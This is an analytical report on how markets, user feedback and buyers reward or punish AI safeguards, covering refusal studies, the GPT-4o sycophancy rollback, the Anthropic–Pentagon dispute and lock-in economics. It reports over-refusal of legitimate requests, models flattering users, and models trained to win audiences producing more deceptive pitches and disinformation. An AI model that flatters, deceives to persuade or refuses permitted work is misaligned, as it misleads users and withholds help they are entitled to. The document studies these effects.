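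Explaining refusals seems to help less when there are more of them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people read replies to 18 general questions. Some of the replies were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. With two refusals, adding a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.2 to 1.4, which could be chance. So a developer whose model refuses too often probably can't fix the problem by having it explain its refusals.

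In this experiment the model refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the request was dangerous, but the results are still relevant to the hope that customers will reward caution. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When a system sometimes admitted that it couldn't answer, participants didn't trust its other answers more. But they had nothing at stake. Someone who had just paid a fine because of a false answer about tax law would be much less satisfied with it, and professional buyers have more reason to check answers.

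### Why the measures disagree

The same person can vote against a refusal, rate it poorly and still keep using the model. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is lethal, because she wants to recognise an overdose, and the model refuses. If she saw the refusal beside another model's full answer, she would vote for the answer, and Pasch would count a loss for the model that refused. If a survey asked about the refusal, she would give it 1 out of 5, and Nahar and colleagues would count her as a very unhappy user. But if she then explained that she was a nurse, got the information and kept chatting for ten minutes, Kireyev would count her as a user who stayed.

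Refusals may also do little to change a user's opinion of the product as a whole. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the entire system at the end, and systems that refused scored about the same as the one that never did, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that always answered. But the session took about 17 minutes, and a small annoyance can matter more after months of daily use.

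None of these studies followed people for long enough to find out whether users cancel their subscriptions after a refusal, which is the important question for a developer's survival. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the users who eventually gave up had run into only one failure to make progress. That suggests a single bad experience can matter, but those failures were mostly different from safety refusals, and some of the users might have left anyway.

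### What developers learn from approval

Votes and ratings also affect the next model, because developers use them in training. In a common method, the model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If the scores partly reflect what users enjoy, the model gradually becomes more enjoyable, and a safeguard that users dislike can weaken without anybody deciding to remove it. Nahar and colleagues point out that a model trained on such ratings could learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

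In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

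Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

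The episode supports both sides of the argument about competition. Trying to please users made the product worse and could have hurt vulnerable people. But OpenAI used feedback from the wider release to spot the mistake and reversed the update within days. Flattery is unusually easy to notice, though. If an update had made the model slightly more willing to help with fraud, the users who benefited would have had no reason to complain.

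In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models are trained mainly to win over an audience. They told two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and to stay truthful. An audience of 20 invented characters, played by another AI model, chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions, and in one variant also on the audience's stated reasons.

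With the second kind of training, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama won about 56% of its sales contests, and the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. El and Zou also showed Llama's pitches to real people, who chose the trained version 56% of the time, so the gain in sales appeal was not limited to the simulated audience.

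Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm tested. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. I am also not convinced that the deception won the contests, because Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% but its sales hardly improved. Some of the increase may be a side effect of the training rather than a tactic that helps the model win. Either way, a company that trained a model like this would get more deception without having asked for it.

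Commercial developers don't train models only on what users like, and some of their tools reward responses that users like less. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which can replace human raters during training. Several scored flat refusals highest when the user had a malicious motive, and they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, although people liked it best. Training can therefore make a model more likely to refuse than its users would like, to a degree that depends on how the developer weighs the different scores.

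Competition could lead companies to give more weight to popularity, especially as the effect of refusals on users becomes easier to measure. Kireyev's method needs only ordinary chat logs and costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, so almost any company with a chatbot could use it to estimate how many users leave a conversation because of a refusal. He warns against using it to maximise engagement alone. Companies have no equally cheap way to count the frauds or attacks that the same refusals prevented.

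## Business and government buyers who reward or punish safeguards

Businesses have more reason than most individual users to pay for safety, because they face the consequences when a model fails their customers. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot wrongly promises a customer a full refund, the agency has to either pay it or refuse and deal with an angry customer.

### Who pays for accidents

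Tsoy's economic model, in which one AI developer supplies several competing firms such as travel agencies, gives a fairly exact account of this incentive. Events happen in the following order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using its AI.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, such as examples of difficult questions about cancellations.
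4. The agencies compete for travellers.

The agencies bear the cost of accidents, which Tsoy takes to mean damaged reputations and fines. The developer bears none of it directly. It gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer product. An agency's cost of serving one traveller is

$$a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the amount of safety data, $a$ is the cost that remains however much data there is, $b$ is the cost that data can reduce, and $\beta$ is how quickly data reduces it. Suppose $b$ is 20 cents and $\beta$ is 0.5, so that $n^{\beta}$ is the square root of $n$. One unit of data leaves 20 cents of avoidable cost, four units leave 10 cents, and sixteen leave 5. Halving the avoidable cost always takes four times as much data, so even an agency that pays for every accident will stop well short of perfect safety.

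An agency stops collecting data when another unit would cost more than it saves. Tsoy's formula for this point implies that if accidents became twice as expensive, the agency would collect about 59% more data, which would prevent only about 21% of the avoidable accidents.

The developer's data help every agency, but each example helps less because it isn't about travel. Tsoy allows for this by raising the developer's amount of data to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is also 0.5, 100 of the developer's examples are worth ten of an agency's own, and the developer would need 16 times as much data to halve the avoidable cost by itself.

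As the developer adds data, each agency cuts back its own by an equivalent amount. The chatbot therefore becomes safer for travellers only once the developer has added more than the agency would have added alone. Up to that point, the agency pays extra for a safer model because the model saves it work, as a restaurant might pay extra for washed lettuce.

Competition makes each agency spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win bookings from its rivals. Those bookings add to its own profit but not to the industry's. With five agencies that sell similar trips (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and a $\beta$ of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency wants about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit.

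More competitors don't always mean more safety, though. Under the same assumptions, an agency in a market of five would want about a quarter less data than an agency in a market of two, because it would have fewer bookings and so save less by making each one safer.

The developer tends to spend too little on safety data because it pays for the data before it bargains over fees, so each agency can hold out for a share of the benefit. If the developer gets half of each agency's gain through a flat subscription, and the exponent on its data is again 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Charging by the amount of text, as many developers do, further reduces its incentive to collect data. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to collect more, but they bargain separately.

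Tsoy argues that a rival developer or a free open-weight model would push fees down without changing how much anyone spends on safety, because a better alternative only changes how the agencies and the developer divide the gain. This is encouraging for constrained models, but it holds only while the agencies stay with the developer. If they move to the open-weight model, they lose the developer's safety data, and the total gain is generally lower.

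These results cover only harm to the agency itself, so they leave out catastrophic risks and most harm to third parties. Competition between travel agencies may well lead to chatbots that quote the right refund, but it gives no agency a reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons.

### When buyers can't see what they are buying

Tsoy assumes the agencies know how safe the model is. In practice they often don't, so they may not pay for safety even when it would benefit them. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in his 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'" (a lemon is a car with hidden faults).

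Suppose a model with strong safeguards costs its developer $9 per user to supply and is worth $10 to a bank, while one with weak safeguards costs $5 and is worth $6. If the bank can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will offer at most $8. The developer of the safer model would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market or weakens its safeguards. The bank ends up with a model with weak safeguards, although it would have paid $9 for the safer one.

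How much this matters for AI depends on how rare the failures are. A bank that tests a model on 1,000 conversations will easily notice if it misquotes a fee once in a hundred conversations. But if one model leaks a customer's data once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 100,000, the test will most likely find no leaks from either, since the chance of a clean result is about 90% for the worse model and 99% for the better one. The bank would then have no good reason to pay more for a model that is ten times safer.

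An independent auditor could help by running millions of tests and publishing the results, which no single customer would find worthwhile. The auditor's certificate is useful only if it is harder for careless developers to get than for careful ones. It may also lose its value if the auditor depends on income from the developers it judges.

Developers can already get certificates for information security. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, officials also approved Claude for unclassified government work at the highest levels of cloud security. Buyers can use such approvals mainly to judge whether a supplier can protect their data, and much less to judge how often a model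 gives dangerous advice.

A developer can also offer to pay for accidents itself. In Tsoy's equations, moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer raises the fee to match and changes nothing else. This result depends on everyone already knowing how safe the model is. When buyers don't know, the offer helps them judge the model's safety, because it costs a developer more if its model fails more often.

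### Why a newcomer may face less pressure

Buyers who can't inspect a product often rely on the brand, which ought to favour established companies with good safety records. But Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, argue that a well-known company can also be at a disadvantage, since it faces more pressure over safety than a newcomer does. The public is more likely to discover its safety failures because so many people use its model, and some regulation applies only to developers that train with a lot of computing power.

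In their mathematical model, two companies divide their training data between performance and safety. Each wants the best performance it can get while keeping its safety failures below a limit, and the established company's limit is stricter. When the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer faces no safety limit at all, the amount of data the newcomer needs to match its rival's performance is roughly proportional to

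$$\left(\sqrt{L} - \sqrt{\tau}\right)^{-2/\nu}$$

Here $L$ measures how much the most useful answers differ from the safest ones, $\tau$ is the level of safety failures that the established company can tolerate (assumed to be below $L$), and $\nu$ is how quickly errors fall as data increase. The result is finite, so a newcomer can catch up with an established company that has unlimited data, because that company has given up some performance for safety and can't regain it with more data.

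Jagadeesan and colleagues use $\nu = 0.34$ for language models, which makes the exponent about −5.9. Doubling the difference in the brackets would then cut the amount of data the newcomer needs by a factor of about 59. If the safest answers were also the most useful, $L$ would be zero and the newcomer would have no such advantage. A developer therefore has less to fear from a careless newcomer as it gets better at making safeguards that don't reduce performance.

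The crucial assumption is that customers choose on performance alone, and that safety matters only because of the threat of scandal. This seems reasonable for people who want help with homework, but less so for a bank, which would probably ask an unknown supplier for more evidence of safety than it asks of a famous one. Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern either, since it entered the market after OpenAI and presented itself as the more cautious of the two.

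### How much of Anthropic's growth safety can explain

Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, reported in a November 2026 securities filing that its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold growth looks like strong evidence that customers reward safeguards.

But Anthropic was already selling itself on safety a year earlier, so its reputation alone can't explain the increase. Over that year, its models became much more capable and businesses bought more AI. Safety may still have contributed, because it becomes more valuable as companies let models do more. A model that can send emails and move money can do more serious damage before anyone checks its work than one that only drafts emails.

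The quarter is better evidence, but only that broad filters clearly didn't prevent rapid growth. Fable was on sale throughout the quarter, and for the first weeks it had the broadest filters Anthropic had ever used. Revenue might have been even higher without them.

There is little public evidence about what business buyers look for, and surveys would help. Menlo Ventures' estimates of Anthropic's share of the business market, for example, don't explain why companies chose it.

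For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing each product. Claude stood out for the quality of its answers, ChatGPT for its interface, and Grok, a rival known for looser rules, for its content policy. The respondents were individual users, and half of those who gave an occupation were developers or students, so their answers may differ from those of a company's purchasing department.

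The survey also couldn't have detected much demand for safety, because safety wasn't among the nine reasons. The closest was agreement with the product's censorship or content policy, which has little to do with whether a model will leak a customer's records. The complaints are more informative. The two most common were about invented facts and content filtering, so these users wanted more reliability, which protects them, and less filtering, which mostly protects other people.

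Some companies seem to pay for more than performance. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad index of tests. Running the full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi and $3,753 with Opus, so a company that stays with Opus pays about 54% more for similar scores.

This difference can't be treated as the amount buyers pay for safety, because Opus was nearly twice as fast, and Taboga lists several other things that protect established suppliers, including product bundles, switching costs and the capacity to serve many customers. Taboga also lists "contractual trust", but a company can trust a supplier to honour a contract without caring what the supplier's model refuses to do.

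The most direct evidence that safety attracts customers is still what salespeople and partners have said. A Salesforce manager, for example, told Kahn that finance and health care customers preferred Anthropic for its security. This is believable because accidents in those industries are expensive. Better models are a simpler explanation for the rest of Anthropic's growth.

### The Pentagon dispute

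The US Department of War, still widely called the Pentagon, openly punished Anthropic for a safeguard. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had already adapted its product to government work. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded risk scores but had no monitoring system that could block requests. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals using the ordinary commercial version in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to get it suitable access. Such conflicts are relatively easy to settle because both sides want the model to help with legitimate work.

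In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

These two limits existed only in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits didn't slow Claude down or make it refuse anything, so the alignment tax was essentially zero. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such terms at all.

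On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that many other vendors had never raised these concerns. He gave the company three days to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or possibly invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. The government then designated it a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work.

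Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hardly have hurt Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous because many large companies do some defence work. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

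Because the government had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again, more fully, on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it couldn't trust the company.

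The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

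Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation that Lin struck down is unlawful and the one under the other law stands.

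Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The concern is reasonable, because commanders need to know that a tool will work when it matters. But it better justifies buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, than stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for its accounting.

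The dispute also resembles the market for lemons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A buyer that can't inspect a product has to judge the seller instead. Anthropic's public caution may reassure a bank, but the Pentagon took it as a reason for distrust. Lin doubted that the distrust was sincere, because the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract right after the designation and the government later discussed using Mythos in sensitive work.

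In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A smaller developer with the same two limits might have given in, because it couldn't afford months of litigation or the loss of every customer with a defence contract. Anthropic's private customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, but Lin ruled in its favour in March, so its revenue is a poor guide to what a fully enforced ban would have cost.

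Hegseth's threat was credible partly because he could turn to other suppliers. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, or try to compel one of the companies by law.

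## How network effects and switching costs decide which product becomes the default

Unlike the Pentagon, some customers can't easily switch suppliers. A customer who would lose a lot by switching has less power over its supplier, and one whose colleagues, software and business partners all rely on the same product may not want to switch at all. Economists have studied such markets since the 1980s and found that a whole market, as well as a single customer, can become locked in to one product. This could help or hurt a model with stronger safeguards, depending largely on which product gets ahead first.

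### Why popularity can feed on itself

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of network effects. A telephone can reach more people as more people own one, a popular computer attracts more software, and the owner of a popular car can find a mechanic more easily. AI models are more like the computer and the car than the telephone. A chatbot can answer a question well even if nobody else uses it, but programmers write more tools for a popular model, and employers can more easily find staff who know it.

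Buyers often have to guess how popular a product will become. In Katz and Shapiro's model, several firms sell equally good products at the same cost, and firm $i$ can charge

$$p_i = A + v(y_i) - z$$

Here $A$ is the most any customer would pay for a product that nobody else used, $v(y_i)$ is the extra value of the network that customers expect firm $i$ to have, and $z$ is the total number of units that all firms sell. Units are scaled so that each extra sale lowers the price by $1.

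Suppose customers expect a newcomer to attract no customers. Then $v$ is zero for the newcomer, and once the established firm sells $A$ units, the newcomer can't charge anything. The customers' expectation comes true even though the newcomer's product is just as good. If they had expected the newcomer to win, it could have won. With the same costs and tastes, there may also be an outcome in which the firms share the market.

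Companies therefore try hard to shape what customers expect. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this research, describes sellers who exaggerate their sales, announce products early and court influential customers. Buyers may also favour a firm that could clearly improve its product if it had to, even if it never does. This might help a constrained developer. When Anthropic sold Fable to everyone and kept Mythos for a few, customers could see that it could offer more.

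### Users who wait for each other

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) finds that if all the firms in an industry want the same thing and know it, the industry can't get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available.

Suppose two hospitals use AI agents that have to work together. Each would prefer to switch to a safer model, but only if the other does too. If each knows this about the other, the first can switch and rely on the second to follow. If neither is sure what the other wants, both may wait, even though both would gain from switching. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia".

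With hundreds of hospitals, the first to switch would have to trust a long chain of predictions about what the rest will do, and Farrell and Klemperer doubt that any would. Talking to each other helps, but less so when the hospitals disagree about which model to adopt. A very large customer can sometimes get the others to switch, because its adoption alone makes the new product worth having for them.

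Users can also move to a new product too readily. New customers who choose it don't consider the loss to people who stay on the old one, whose network stops growing. If the old product were a constrained model, its users might lose their network faster than is good for users as a whole.

### How chance can pick the winner

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described how two technologies compete when each improves as more people adopt it. In this version, one product is constrained and the other is less constrained:

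1. A customer arrives. Half of all customers are cautious and like the constrained product better, the other half are impatient and like its rival better, and they arrive in random order.
2. The customer compares the two products, counting both personal taste and the improvements that earlier customers brought about, then picks the better one and keeps it.
3. That choice makes the chosen product slightly better for everyone who arrives later.
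4. The next customer arrives and does the same.

At first, all customers follow their own taste. But if $n_A$ people have chosen the constrained product and $n_B$ its rival, even an impatient customer will choose the constrained product once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{g}{s}$$

where $g$ is how much better an impatient customer likes the rival when neither product has any users, and $s$ is how much each adopter improves a product. From then on everybody chooses the constrained product, so its lead only grows. The rival wins in the same way if it gets far enough ahead to attract the cautious customers.

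Suppose cautious customers prefer the constrained product by 3.5 points, impatient ones prefer the rival by 5.5 points, and each adopter adds one point to the appeal of the product they choose. The constrained product wins for good if it ever gets six customers ahead, and the rival wins if it gets four ahead. Until then, each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower the constrained product's lead by one. Starting even, the constrained product has a 40% chance of winning, and it takes 24 customers on average for either product to win. If the constrained product started three customers ahead, its chance would be 70%. Luck or a small head start can therefore decide the market, even when customers' tastes and the products are the same.

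Changing the result early takes a far smaller subsidy. When the less constrained product is four customers ahead, a subsidy of just over half a point would be enough for the next cautious customer to choose the constrained one. After another 100 customers, it would have to exceed 100 points. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in. He also warned that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing product might drive out the winner.

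This model is simpler than the AI market in several ways. Nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and customers never switch. Each new adopter improves a technology by as much as the last one did, without limit. Arthur noted that if the improvements level off, the two technologies may be able to share the market. Leveling off seems likely for AI models, since the ten-thousandth tool that programmers build for a model probably adds much less than the tenth. On the other hand, the model assumes that customers don't think about what later customers will choose. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that lock-in can become more likely if they do.

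### How large a lead a constrained product needs

A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the cost of safeguards affects the result. Suppose the safeguards cost each user $c$, and a product's network is worth $b$ times its share of the market. (Earlier, $b$ was the value of a safeguard to its buyer.) If the constrained product has share $s$, it gives each user $bs - c$, and the rival gives $b(1-s)$. Users prefer the constrained product only if

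$$s > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2b}$$

If $b$ is $10 and $c$ is $2, the constrained product needs more than 60% of the market to attract everyone, and with less than that it loses everyone. If better filters cut $c$ to 50 cents, the threshold falls to 52.5%. But if $b$ is $1 and $c$ is $2, no head start is enough, because even a network that included everybody wouldn't make up for the safeguards.

Some users, such as banks, actually want the safeguards. Suppose users range evenly from those who would lose $8 from them to those who would gain $4. The average is still a loss of $2. If all users keep choosing whichever product is better for them at current shares, the market ends up like this:

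| Network benefit $b$ | Final share of the constrained product |
|---|---|
| $0 | 33% |
| $1 | 30% |
| $3 | 17% |
| $5 | 0% |
| $10 | 100% if it starts above 75%, 0% if it starts below |

When network effects are weak, both products survive, and the constrained one serves the users who value it most. As network effects get stronger, some of those users leave for the larger network. Once network effects reach $4, the products can't coexist. Between $4 and $8, the less constrained product always wins because more people prefer it. Above $8, the winner depends on which product starts ahead. Economists call this tipping, where each user who joins one product makes the next more likely to join it too.

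With $b$ at $10, the constrained product now needs 75% instead of 60%, although the average cost of the safeguards hasn't changed. The users who dislike the safeguards most leave first, which makes the product worth less to everyone else. A developer that looks only at the average cost could overestimate how secure its lead is. The remedy is to help the users who lose most from the safeguards, such as the biologists and security specialists whose work Fable's filters interrupted.

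If the two products were compatible, so that their users could share the same tools, everyone would get the whole network benefit with either product and would choose by taste alone. The constrained product would then get 33% of the market, as in the first row. Its share would nearly double if it had started with 17%, but it would lose about two thirds of its users if it had started with the entire market.

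Katz and Shapiro found the same conflict of interest in their model, where firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility and smaller firms tend to favour it. A smaller firm can build an adapter without the leader's agreement, which a common standard usually requires. An AI developer has in effect built an adapter if its model accepts the same commands as the leader's, because customers who switch to it can keep most of their software.

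### What a switching cost delays

Network effects tie users to each other, while switching costs tie each customer to a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer start with a simple case in which two suppliers can each serve a customer for $20 a year, and switching would cost the customer $15. In the second year, the current supplier can charge almost $35, because a customer who switched would pay the $15 plus at least $20 to the rival. Both suppliers foresee this, so they cut their first-year price to $5 to win the customer. The customer pays $40 over the two years, the same as without the switching cost.

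In practice it seldom works out this neatly, and Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall. Switching costs also make customers less able to influence safeguards. If the supplier added a safeguard in the second year that cost the customer $4, it could keep the customer by charging $31 instead of $35. The same price cut could keep the customer if the supplier dropped a safeguard worth $4 to them. Customers who can't easily leave may put up with a safeguard they dislike or the loss of one they need.

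A switching cost may only postpone a loss of market share. In the earlier market, $b$ is $10 and every user loses $2 from the safeguards. If switching also costs $4, nobody switches while the constrained product's share is between 40% and 80%. Its users leave if its share falls below 40%, and the rival's users move to it if its share rises above 80%.

New users have nothing to switch from, so they still follow the 60% threshold. If the constrained product starts with 55% of the market, its existing users stay but every new user chooses the rival. By the time the market has grown by 37.5%, the constrained product is down to 40%, and soon its old users start leaving too. The fall to 40% takes a little over three years if the market grows 10% a year, and less than six months if it doubles every year. Switching costs therefore protect an established product much less when the market is growing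 fast, as the market for AI models still is.

Switching costs can help a small newcomer. A large supplier that has to charge everybody the same price may prefer to keep its price high for existing customers rather than cut it to attract new ones. A rival with weaker safeguards could then sign up people who have never used an AI model at work, without taking any customers from the leader.

### The dispute over QWERTY

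Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior product. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters this way in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Remington sold typewriters with this layout, typists learned it, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932 and reportedly 35% faster, never caught on.

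The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. In Farrell and Klemperer's summary, he argued that QWERTY gained its lead through small accidents, including a prominent contest won by an unusually good typist who happened to use it, and then survived although better designs existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was mixed and weak, and that its advantage might be only a few percent. If so, retraining might not be worthwhile for someone who already types well on QWERTY, even if it didn't matter which keyboard other people used.

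But this doesn't explain why beginners also learn QWERTY, since they have no old habits to unlearn. Farrell and Klemperer calculate that if typing takes up a fifth of someone's working time and QWERTY is 5% worse, a beginner who learns it gives up about 1% of their earnings. Beginners still choose it, so using the same keyboard as everybody else must be worth at least that much to them. This calculation assumes that QWERTY is worse, though. If it is just as good as Dvorak, beginners need no other reason to learn it.

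David's history shows how an accident could have mattered, but not that another keyboard would have won without it. Liebowitz and Margolis give good reasons to doubt that QWERTY was a costly mistake. They also point out that keyboards competed vigorously at the time, but a design from 1932 came too late to be part of that competition. The case is good evidence that a standard can last for more than a century, but not that the world would be much better off with a different one.

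Liebowitz and Margolis also object more generally that ownership and contracts can solve many of these problems. A company that owns a better product can profit by paying people to switch. Suppose everyone uses the less constrained product in the market where $b$ is $10 and $c$ is $2. The constrained developer could promise each user just over $12 if nobody else joined, and nothing if everybody did. Each user would then be better off accepting, no matter what the others did, so all of them would join and the developer would pay nothing.

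Farrell and Klemperer agree that such contracts could work in theory, but note that companies don't seem to use them much. A new company may not have enough money to make the promise believable, and buyers may suspect a catch in the small print.

Some predictions of lock-in have also failed. Spulber (2008) notes that the European Commission was badly wrong when it expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its rivals. One failure doesn't refute the theory, but it is a good reason not to assume that every market with network effects will tip toward a single product.

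Both sides of this dispute judge a product by how well it serves its users, but many AI safeguards protect people who don't use the product. With $b$ at $10 and $c$ at $2, each user would be $2 better off if they all used the less constrained product. If they were stuck with the constrained one, Liebowitz and Margolis's contracts might well help them switch. But if the safeguards saved other people $20 per user, society would be much better off if the users stayed where they were.

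### When lock-in would protect the safeguards

Lock-in would protect a default product with stronger safeguards if it already had a clear lead and users would lose much less by accepting the safeguards than by switching. Slow market growth would also help, because rivals would have fewer new customers to recruit. Close ties between old and new users would help too, for example if new employees had to use whatever model their company already had.

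The safeguards would also have to last. Even when customers are tied to a developer, it can still change its safeguards, and a company with a secure lead could drop an unpopular one to please its users or save money. This would be harder if other companies had built products that depended on the safeguard, or if the company's contracts required it. A safeguard would be hardest to avoid if it were in a layer that all the rival products share.

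Much also depends on multi-homing, or using several competing products at once. Customers don't have to switch if they can use a constrained model for most work and an open-weight model for whatever the constrained one refuses. The constrained model can then remain the default while doing very little to protect third parties. But multi-homing also makes it easier for a safer model to challenge a less constrained market leader, since a hospital could add the safer model for patient records and keep the old one for everything else. Carl Shapiro has argued that exclusive contracts are especially harmful in markets with network effects, and one reason is that they prevent customers from multi-homing.

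The same forces would entrench a less constrained product if it got ahead while a more careful developer was still testing. Shapiro and Hal Varian's guide to business strategy, which Farrell and Klemperer cite, quotes a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, the head of Intel, that an incompatible newcomer has to be "ten times better". Making the safeguards less of a drawback for users might not be enough by then. Even if they were no drawback, the threshold in the example would only fall to 50%, and a constrained product that arrived late with 10% of the market would still lose. It would need a much better model, tools that work with the leader's, or a customer large enough to bring others along.

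## How firmly customers are held, and where open-weight models gain share

When customers can easily leave the market leader or add a second product, a careful newcomer benefits and a careful leader does worse. People who chat with AI models often use several, while most software built on a model stays with one supplier. Open-weight models have gained a lot of market share on OpenRouter, a marketplace with unusually detailed figures, but its customers can switch more easily than most.

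### What could hold a customer

Taboga lists the main obstacles to switching as lost chat history, agent set-up, tool connections and links to other software. Stored memory, familiarity and the data developers collect from users can also keep customers from leaving.

| Source of lock-in | Why it holds customers | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The product adapts to what a user has told it | Using several products from the start |
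| Agent set-up | Staff have configured permissions, workflows and tests for one agent | Software that can send a task to any model |
| Tool connections | Staff would have to set up logins and access rules again | Shared standards for connecting tools |
| Stored memory | Saved material is hard to export | Keeping the material on the customer's own systems |
| Familiarity | Users know how to get good results from one model | The developer replacing that model |
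| Usage data | A developer with more users can train a better model | Rivals training on the leader's answers |

Some of these remedies work only partly. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easier to reconnect them. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applications still handle logins and model choice differently, and that stored memory is hard to export. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of AI suppliers that compete with their own customers, predicts that software that works with any model will lower switching costs over time. Such software will probably help least where a company has built its product around one model's special features.

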